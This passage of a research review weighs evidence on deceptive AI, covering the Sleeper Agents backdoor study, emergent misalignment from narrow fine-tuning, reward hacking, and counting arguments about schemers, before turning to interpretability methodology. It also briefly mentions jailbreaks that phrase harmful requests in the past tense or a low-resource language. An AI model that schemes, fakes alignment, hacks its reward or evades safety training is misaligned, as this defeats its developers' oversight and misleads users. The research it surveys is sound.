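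Hubinger replied that the models reasoned deceptively during safety training itself, while they were producing the good answers it rewarded. This partly answers the objection, because a backdoor that stays inactive during safety training gives gradient descent little to correct, whereas this reasoning was active. But the reasoning came from the researchers' own training. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" was perhaps too strong and called the results "evidence but not definitive evidence". He also said that he and his co-authors had not seen deceptive alignment arise naturally. His claim was therefore about whether deceptive reasoning survives safety training, and the experiment gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce it in the first place.

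Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. The experiment supports this for a backdoor that researchers put into large models. It supports this for naturally arising deception only if such deception is similar enough to the backdoor inside the network.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Other models have become misaligned in ways that their training data did not specify. Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to complete code insecurely and found, by accident, that the models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**. They have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026)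 describes an independent case in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Nobody trained these models to misbehave in general, so the fact that they do is evidence about reach. The fine-tuning data are ambiguous in the same way as the bracket strings, because they fit both "give bad financial advice" and "behave badly". The model's answers to questions outside finance show which of the two it learned.

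A toy model shows why gradient descent might favour the broad solution. Suppose the strength of bad behaviour in each domain is 3*s* + *n*, where *s* is a weight shared by all domains and *n* is a weight specific to that domain. Fine-tuning on finance requires 3*s* + *n* = 1. The narrow solution, *s* = 0 and *n* = 1, fits perfectly, but gradient descent from zero moves *s* three times as fast as *n* and stops at *s* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.1. Bad behaviour in every other domain is then 0.9, even though the data contained no examples from those domains. If the data also include good medical advice, the solution nearest the starting point has *s* at about 0.16, and bad behaviour in the remaining domains falls to 0.47.

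The toy model assumes that the shared weight has more influence than the specific one, which researchers would have to establish for a real network. Soligo and co-authors (2026) make a related claim about language models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team compared broad and narrow misalignment and argued that the broad kind is easier to induce.

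Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule of one fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well. The broad solution is therefore unlikely to result from one particular schedule, but a narrow solution could still exist. The toy model has one, and gradient descent starting from zero would not reach it with any step size.

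#### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Broad misalignment can still vary from question to question. Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict, before fine-tuning, which questions would later draw harmful answers. They used 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four fine-tuning datasets. The test set was 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

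Prompts farther from the fine-tuning data tended to get less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These figures may make the method look better than it is, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best correlation. However, the pattern held across many layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

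Distance from the training data may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and such prompts leave more room for harm, as a request for a poem does compared with a request for a translation. Li and colleagues found no strong relation between openness and distance in the insecure-code dataset, so openness alone cannot explain the result there. The scoring was also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.60 between the language model's scores and human scores on 200 answers.

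Code versions of the data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice versions with the same content. For example, the researchers turned a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music. The test questions were closer in form to the advice than to the code, so part of what looked like a general tendency towards misalignment was a tendency to carry behaviour over to similar prompts.

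What a model has already learned also affects how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with five artificial domains in which misalignment spread more when researchers fine-tuned the model on bad answers to a task it had learned well than on bad answers to one it had learned poorly.

#### Is there one direction for misalignment?

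Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model adopting an evil persona, and part of the evidence comes from finished models. Soligo and co-authors (2025) found a direction associated with misaligned answers by subtracting a model's average internal activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The directions were very similar across models they had fine-tuned on different datasets, with most cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

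Li and colleagues repeated this with a wider range of data. In the language model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Even the same content could give different directions, as in a Qwen model where the similarity between medical advice and its code version was only 0.46.

They then removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model they had fine-tuned on medical advice, which made the model more misaligned. Removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned. The high similarity in the earlier work may have come from the shared advice format rather than from a general feature of misalignment.

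Li and colleagues also prompted models to adopt an evil persona, without fine-tuning them. The resulting evil answers showed no trend with distance from the fine-tuning data. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. That is too strong as a general conclusion, since a persona that a model learns from data could depend on context, while one set by a prompt applies everywhere. But the result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on the same persona as the prompt.

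#### Reversing the misalignment

Claims about whether misalignment persists can depend on equally superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

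This does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The two studies started from different kinds of misalignment and trained their models further in different ways, so neither supports a general claim about whether misalignment persists.

### Misbehaviour that begins with rewards

Few developers would knowingly fine-tune a product on bad medical advice. A more ordinary source of bad behaviour is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn reward. If the reward is flawed, the model may exploit the flaw, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

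Li and colleagues list a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors as one that produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning with reward hacking. This result is closer to the reach claim than results from fine-tuning on a harmful dataset, because developers can create a flawed reward by mistake. Estimating the risk in ordinary training would still require knowing how often rewards have such flaws, how often models learn to exploit them, and how often the resulting behaviour spreads to other tasks.

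Even a high estimate of how often training produces misaligned models would not measure how often it produces deceptively aligned ones. Tests for emergent misalignment count openly harmful answers, which a deceptively aligned model would have reason to avoid. A model that learns to cheat because cheating earns reward also differs from one that earns reward honestly while waiting for a chance to pursue another aim.

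### Path dependence

In his talk, Hubinger tries to predict deceptive alignment without such experiments. He argues that it is the default outcome of machine learning, but he says researchers understand inductive biases poorly, so he considers both high and low **path dependence**. If it is high, training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learns along the way. If it is low, similar training procedures produce much the same model whatever happens early on.

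If training is highly path-dependent, one has to ask how many changes lead to a deceptive model and how much each improves performance, since gradient descent follows steps that help immediately. If path dependence is low, one can ignore the path training took and ask which of the models that fit the data is simplest.

In both cases Hubinger assumes that training will eventually be varied enough for the model to understand exactly what its developers want. He mentions a game-playing agent whose training levels always had a gold coin at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin, and developers can correct this by moving the coin. But if a model fully understands the goal, developers cannot tell from more examples like this whether it shares the goal or only acts as though it does.

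As evidence for high path dependence, he cites the hundred copies of BERT that generalised differently after the same fine-tuning, and the large differences between repeated runs of reinforcement learning. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking, where he thinks what the network learns first doesn't affect what it finally learns. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent produces a given function about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that perform well. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible.

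A companion post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), breaks path dependence into questions that experiments can answer, including how well a model halfway through training predicts the finished one and how well one run predicts another. The post leaves open whether the answers are correlated. The experiments on question formation and fading in-context learning suggest that the answers depend on the training procedure, since some runs differed by seed and others changed strategy late in training.

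If path dependence is high, testing a model for deception halfway through training is useful, and an early correction may last. However, two laboratories with slightly different training procedures might get models with different aims. If path dependence is low, their models should be more alike, but a reorganisation of the model late in training could undo a safety property that had seemed stable.

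The emergent misalignment experiments give a little evidence of low path dependence, since Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule and still found no well-aligned alternative. But they studied fine-tuning from existing weights, and those weights already predicted which questions would go wrong. The result is also compatible with high path dependence during pretraining.

### Counting schemers

The best-known theoretical argument does not depend on the path training takes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith writes that much of the case for expecting schemers relies on some version of a counting argument. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A sincerely aligned model has to value gold coins, and a model that only wants reward has to value reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training helps it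 gain power to pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any model that earns high reward. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it.

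Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, this might not matter much. Carlsmith illustrates the point with a made-up example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and large training runs have far more steps than that.

He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

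#### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope reply that the same counting argument wrongly predicts that training will almost always produce a network that fails on new data. It predicts this because far more of the networks that fit the training data fail on new data than generalise.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Mitchell's learner without bias would pick a function uniformly at random from all those that fit the training examples. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, that function would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalise.

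Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that resembles *Sleeper Agents* in reverse. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, which produced networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracy close to chance. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy. The existence of a network that fits the training data is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training would find it.

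They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody does not justify a number that low. It shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict the result of training, which undermines one argument for expecting scheming but is not evidence that scheming is rare.

#### Two replies

In reply, Carlsmith supposes that Bob's city also has many more cinemas than golf courses, and that Bob went golfing. This shows that people do not always choose the most numerous option, but we learn little from it about Bob's taste in food. To use the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming, Belrose and Pope would need to name a property that training favours and that sincere models have but schemers lack. Behaving consistently on new data may not be enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Carlsmith adds that some arguments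 in his report depend on the path of training and need a separate answer.

Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope should count programs instead of functions, including every way to fill in the parts of a program that have no effect. If a program's bits are random, a rule that needs *k* particular bits has probability 2^−*k*. A short general rule leaves more bits free than a long list of memorised answers, so a count of programs correctly predicts generalisation.

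He then applies this to goals. Suppose specifying the aligned goal takes *a* bits, and specifying that a goal is long-term takes *l* bits. A deceptive model needs a long-term goal, but almost any will do, so only the *l* bits are fixed. If *l* is 20 and *a* is 30, deceptive goals are 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as the aligned goal.

The conclusion depends on *l* being smaller than *a*, which Hubinger acknowledges could be disputed. Another commenter pointed out that many different goals might earn high reward without deception. If there were 1,024 of them, each needing 30 bits, the advantage in this example would disappear. One of the essay's authors also saw no reason to expect arguments about random programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is difficult, but thought that mathematics at least prevents mistakes in the reasoning.

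#### Simple goals

A related argument holds that a schemer can have a simpler goal than an aligned model, and that training favours simplicity. Carlsmith says training might do so because a simpler goal could leave more parameters free for getting reward, or because training could prefer simple models even when they get no more reward. Only the second is an inductive bias in the usual sense. He finds the simplicity argument much less persuasive than the counting argument because the difference in simplicity seems small.

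Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no fixed meaning. The argument is circular if the word means whatever training tends to produce, and if it means something measurable, the measurement might favour either side. They mention that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape. This is the kind of evidence Carlsmith asks for, but the behaviour might change less abruptly relative to the network's internal activity than relative to its input. Nobody in the exchange measured this.

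### Which premises the experiments test

For ordinary training to produce a schemer, the model must acquire goals that extend beyond its training tasks and realise that behaving well in training serves those goals. Training must also produce such a model more readily than a sincere one, and later training must fail to correct it.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that later training can fail to remove a backdoor that researchers installed, rather than a goal the model acquired itself. Neither that study nor the fine-tuning experiments test whether ordinary training gives models long-term goals. Carlsmith's argument assumes that the model is already goal-directed and has trained on varied, lengthy tasks. Belrose and Pope question this starting point. They regard a goal as a description of patterns in behaviour. If they are right, training does not choose from a set of separate, countable goals.

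Emergent misalignment is evidence about which models training produces, because it shows fine-tuning extending a narrow pattern to other situations. However, the fine-tuning datasets contained bad behaviour. When training rewards good behaviour, the same tendency could spread good behaviour, as Belrose and Pope would expect. Hubinger could reply that training favours compact general solutions and that deception is one of them. Both views predict emergent misalignment, so observing it should hardly change their relative odds.

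Researchers may be able to replace some of the counting with measurement. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimates volumes in weight space to study which functions random networks tend to compute. Comparing the volumes for schemers and sincere models would be more informative than counting imaginable goals. Researchers would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and the comparison would predict the outcome of training only if gradient descent reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

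## How to design an analysis that supports its claim

The dispute over *Sleeper Agents* arose because an experiment on whether deception survives safety training can't show how often training produces deception. Researchers can avoid such disputes by writing down the exact claim before they choose a method, then working out the least evidence that would support it. Most claims about a feature inside a network fall into four kinds.

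| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from new examples better than chance. To credit training, the probe must also do better than on untrained copies | One final checkpoint, plus untrained copies |
| The model uses it | Changing the information inside the model changes its answers as predicted, and similar changes elsewhere do not | One final checkpoint |
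| Learning required it | Preventing the feature from forming keeps the ability from developing, and an equally strong control intervention does not | New training runs with several seeds |
| The procedure favours it | The feature appears in most runs on data that a model without it could fit equally well, and rival biases don't explain this | Many seeds, with data chosen to separate the rivals |

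This table is organised by claim, whereas Saphra's six-cell grid sorts evidence by where it comes from. Evidence for the claim in one row does not partly support the claim in another. For example, a procedure can favour a feature that has no effect on the model's answers.

### When the final model is enough

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether the model infers an applicant's ethnicity and uses it in its decisions. The auditor's claim is only about the set of weights the bank uses, even though another seed might have produced a fairer model. The auditor can change the inferred ethnicity inside the model and see whether its decisions change, which requires only the final checkpoint.

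Researchers can study only the finished model when a company keeps its earlier checkpoints private. Analyzing a finished model is also faster, since silencing an attention head takes minutes, whereas retraining even a model the size of BERT can take days. If every claim needed evidence from training, researchers could say almost nothing about the models that most people use.

Some researchers also judge an explanation by how useful it is for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests. Barez and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability and list it separately from the study of how models learn. If a monitor works reliably, its users don't need to know when in training the relevant feature arose, but they still need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of interpretability research, points out that a method can look useful on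 a benchmark that has no baseline and no estimate of uncertainty. If a monitor that reads the activity of an untrained network performs equally well, the trained model's internals add nothing to detection.

Biderman and colleagues tell engineers who think later repairs are enough that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next. They consider some safety researchers' concern that harm reduction can't wait for a deeper theory legitimate, and they accept that short-term measures are often necessary. But they blame many recurring failures on the habit of repairing models after training. For example, users can get around some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

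Google Photos shows both the value and the limits of patching a model without explaining its error. The app once labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google switched off the app's recognition of primates, and more than a decade later it still can't recognise a gorilla. The patch stopped an insulting error, which a theory of training could not have done at the time. But it removed a function and left the cause unexplained, so it doesn't help with the next model.

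The pragmatists are right about claims about one deployed system, and about what to do first when it causes harm. Biderman and colleagues are right that testing a repair on one model gives weak evidence about its successors. But their diagnosis that safety failures result from late repairs is a claim about training, and testing it would require models trained differently from the start.

### Writing down the rivals

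Once people know a result, they can usually think of a reason why their favourite explanation predicted it. Researchers should therefore write down the rival explanations, and the result each one predicts, before running the experiment. If the predictions are all the same, the researchers need a different experiment. Psychologists adopted a similar practice, called preregistration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

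*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers also state three choices that most studies leave implicit: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

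where *D* measures the difference between two answers. For a linear probe, each question asks for the label that goes with some internal activity, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and *D* is the classification error.

A probe doesn't test what happens if someone changes the activity, so citing one as evidence that the network uses the information is what the paper calls a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured. The paper doesn't require such precision in exploratory work, which only has to produce hypotheses.

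Biderman and colleagues add that an explanation should predict what the network does with inputs unlike those used to develop it. If an attention head seems to find grammatical subjects in newspaper sentences, the researcher should predict what it will do with questions or poetry before testing it on them.

### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. An untrained network can test interpretability methods in a similar way, because it can't contain anything that training produced.

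In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter for a network's decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a map explains what the network has learned, both changes should alter the map.

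Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Two other methods produced maps that still looked right, with the outline of a bird clearly visible, although their pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced maps much like those of the failing methods.

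The test's result depends on the images, so the test needs images where a good map would differ from an outline of the objects. When a picture contains only one object, an outline of it looks like a good explanation whether or not the outline depends on the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version.

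#### Sparse autoencoders

A more recent case concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then give another language model texts that activate a feature and have it generate an explanation, such as "words about the sea". To score the explanation, they have a language model use it to judge whether the words marked in new texts are ones that activate the feature.

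Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its published starting weights and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In many settings the explanation scores were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared.

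The features themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise. The autoencoders may have found real structure in both cases, since a random network still passes on the regularities of its input. It would be a mistake to cite the explanation score as evidence of learned computation.

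#### How many untrained copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Run the method on the trained network and on *B* untrained copies, and count how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. Then

*p* = (1 + number of such copies) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 untrained copies do as well as the trained model, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs a *p* of about 0.0042 or lower in at least one layer, which requires at least 239 copies. Because the copies don't have to be trained, this is practical for small models.

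In the paper's own test, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes of 100 untrained copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The later layers showed a rising trend, and a larger sample might reveal a significant difference between them and the untrained copies.

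Different controls test different claims. The paper also tested a small Pythia model for knowledge of geography by predicting the coordinates of places from their names. The vectors for the names accounted for about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. They still accounted for 38% after passing through random layers, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than 38%. Because this control kept the trained word vectors, it isolated the effect of training the layers. Randomizing the word vectors too would have tested whether training as a whole had added anything.

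### Several explanations that fit equally well

A method can pass the untrained-network test and still find only one of many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might produce this behaviour alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

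They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 different ways altogether. Larger networks generally had more explanations. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, with the reduction continuing up to about four tasks, but did not bring it down to one.

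A smaller example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this happens. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either neuron doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A search for circuits can therefore return A alone, B alone or both, and each reproduces the network's output without errors. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are equally small.

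A different intervention distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B outputs 0. Likewise, a circuit with only A gives the wrong output when the researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every case. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

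Finding many circuits in one network is a serious problem for claims about training. If a finished network contains 85 perfect circuits, it makes little sense to ask why training favoured the one that a search happened to return. The researcher should report all the candidates found and restrict claims about training to what they have in common. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any of the circuits might serve that purpose, and that their networks are far simpler than language models.

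### Repeating the analysis and forking the run

Testing a finding on other seeds and checkpoints helps a researcher decide how specifically to state it. Tigges and co-authors, cited by Biderman and colleagues, followed circuits across training and model sizes and found that the general mechanisms stayed the same, but the individual components that carried them out changed considerably. "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" might therefore be true of one checkpoint and false of the next, while "some neurons in the middle layers detect indirect objects" holds for both. The seed of an interpretability tool can matter too, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different features.

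Repeating an analysis across checkpoints shows when a feature appears, but two changes that coincide may have a common cause. Forked runs test causation more directly. The researcher continues training from one checkpoint in two or more ways that differ in one factor, then compares the results. The continuations share the same starting weights and training history, so a difference between them can't be due to either of those.

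A fork at 5% of training has 95% of the run still to go, so it costs 0.95 of a full run. Forks at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% cost

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 3.45 full runs

for each seed, or 10.35 for three seeds, beyond the original runs. At the cost of a MultiBERTs run, that would take about 47 days on 16 chips. For a model that trains in an afternoon, it takes a few days on one processor.

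Most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, but many public checkpoints contain only the weights. Forking a run without those averages disturbs training, so the researcher should compare the modified fork with an unchanged copy restarted from the same checkpoint, not with the original run.

The factor that differs between training runs can be a penalty that suppresses the feature, a reward that promotes it, or the training data. Starting the same intervention at several points in training shows whether the feature matters during learning, afterwards, or both.

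### Models with public checkpoints

Researchers who can't afford to train models can use several public collections.

| Collection | Parameters | Training runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 seeds | 28 intermediate ones for each of five runs, final ones for all |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | One seed per size | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | Nine new seeds at each of five sizes | 154 per run |
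| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | One main run per size | Intermediate ones from each stage of training |

Pythia has checkpoints for the untrained weights, for steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then for every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. This makes it much better for studying anything a model learns early than the MultiBERTs, whose intermediate checkpoints begin at step 20,000. The PolyPythias add seeds to the smaller Pythia models. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, lets researchers check whether a pattern from small models also appears in a much larger one.

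The PolyPythias and the original Pythia runs together include ten seeds at a given size. If all ten have a feature, up to 26% of further runs might still lack it, at 95% confidence.

These collections are enough to support the first two claims in the table above and to show when a feature appears and how much it varies. They can't show that learning required the feature, because nobody prevented it from forming in any of these runs. They are also weak evidence that the procedure favours the feature, because ordinary text may force every model to learn it.

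### A worked design for subject–verb agreement

Suppose a researcher studies a small language model that reads from left to right and finds an attention head that attends from each verb to its subject. The researcher wants to write that the model learned this head because subject–verb agreement requires it.

That claim can be rejected without an experiment. The model has to predict the verb before reading it, so a head that attends from the verb can't affect the choice between "is" and "are". To help, a head must attend to the subject from the word just before the verb, as from "cabinets" to "key" in "The key to the cabinets is". Suppose the researcher also finds such a head and restarts the analysis with it.

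The model has 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in all, and trains for 20,000 steps. The researcher trains it with three seeds and saves checkpoints along the way, including the optimiser's averages. Four rival explanations are worth writing down:

- The head attends to the first noun or the nearest one, which is often the subject.
- The head finds the subject, but the model gets the verb's number from somewhere else.
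- The model needed the head while it was learning agreement and no longer does.
- Some broader ability to use distant words produces both the head and the agreement.

#### Is the head what it seems?

The test sentences have to distinguish the subject from the other nouns by position and number. In "Behind the doors the key to the cabinets is", the subject "key" is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb, and both other nouns are plural. The head's score is the share of such sentences in which it attends to the subject more than to any other noun.

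Searching 48 heads for the best one makes false discoveries more likely. The researcher therefore uses half of the sentences to pick the head and the other half to score it, then repeats the whole search on 100 untrained copies of the model. If no untrained copy has a best head that scores as well as the trained model's, *p* is about 0.01.

#### Does the model use it?

Next, the researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "keys" instead of "key", records the head's output just before the verb, and substitutes it for the head's output at the same position when the model runs on the original sentence. If the model uses this head to choose the verb, "are" should become more probable. The researcher repeats the swap with each of the other 47 heads to see whether the effect is specific to this one. Another head may carry the same information, as A and B did in the two-neuron example, so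 the researcher also swaps this head together with each of the others in turn.

#### Did learning require it?

To answer this question, the researcher penalizes attention from the word before the verb to the subject in every head, starting at the first training step. An automatic parser identifies the subjects. In the control runs, the researcher instead applies an equal penalty to attention on an unrelated word at the same distance, as in the control proposed for BERT. With three seeds per condition, this takes six full training runs.

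These runs should come first, because they may make the forks unnecessary. If the models learn agreement as well as usual even though no head finds the subject, learning it did not require such heads. If both penalties harm agreement equally, the claim has no support. The forks are worth running if only the first penalty harms agreement.

The timing of the forks has to suit the run. If the model learns agreement within about 2,000 steps, as in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, learning ends about 10% of the way through the 20,000-step run. A fork at 5% then falls in the middle of learning, and forks at 20, 40 and 80% come well after it. In a run as long as Pythia's, all five forks would come after the model had learned agreement, so none would provide evidence about that learning.

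If the penalty does lasting harm when it starts at 5% of training but no harm when it starts at 20% or later, the head was a scaffold that the model needed only early in training. If the later forks show harm, the model still uses the head at that point, though perhaps only until it learns a substitute. A fork at 80% has only 4,000 steps left to recover, so the researcher should compare all the forks 4,000 steps after they split.

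Each fork must be repeated with the control penalty, which doubles the compute from 10.35 full runs to 20.7. Rewarding the same attention pattern for only the first 10% of training would show whether the head can make agreement appear sooner, and doing this for three seeds adds 0.3 of a run. The six runs with a penalty from the start bring the total to 27 full runs beyond the original three.

#### Does the procedure favour it?

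Here the researcher needs more seeds but no forks. Another 17 ordinary runs would bring the total to 20. If all 20 develop a head that finds the subject, in any layer, up to 14% of runs trained the same way might still lack one.

But the models may have developed these heads because of the text they were trained on. Sentences like "The key to the cabinets is" are evidence against a rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun rather than the subject. The researcher therefore trains another 20 models on text without any sentence in which the two rules give different verbs. If most of these models still develop a head that finds the subject, the training procedure favours such heads over the nearest-noun rule. If few do, the heads in the ordinary runs came from the data.

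The removed sentences will probably be longer than average, and removing them could affect the models in other ways. The researcher should therefore remove the same number of sentences of similar length from the text for the ordinary runs, choosing ones that don't separate the rules. The researcher has to plan this before the first run.

These last two steps add 37 runs, for a total of 67. If one run takes four hours on a single processor, the whole design takes about 11 days on that processor. Answering the first two questions requires only one trained model.

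| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training produced a head that finds subjects | The best heads in untrained copies find them as well, or the head follows the first or nearest noun when the subject is neither |
| The model uses the head to choose the verb | Swapping its output affects the verb no more than swapping other heads, even in combination with possible backups |
| Learning agreement required such heads | Models learn agreement as well as usual while the penalty keeps any such head from forming |
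| The procedure favours such heads | Most models trained on the ambiguous text fit it without one |

### What a reviewer can look for

A reviewer can start with the strongest sentence in the abstract and find its row in the table of claims. A paper that claims only that a deployed model uses some feature doesn't need new training runs, and a reviewer who demands them is making a mistake too. These signs suggest that a paper claims more than its evidence supports:

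- The text says that the model has a feature "because" it needs it, or that training "prefers" it, but the experiments use one final checkpoint.
- The sample size counts test sentences instead of training runs. Ten thousand sentences give a precise estimate for one model, but it is still one model.
- The only baseline is chance, although an untrained copy would have cost almost nothing.
- The only evidence that learning required a feature is that removing it from the finished model does damage.
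- Two curves rise together during training, and the authors infer that one change caused the other.
- Nobody has checked whether a model without the feature could fit the training data.
- The authors present the one circuit that their search returned and don't say whether another seed or setting returns a different one.
- No possible result of the experiments would have counted against the explanation.
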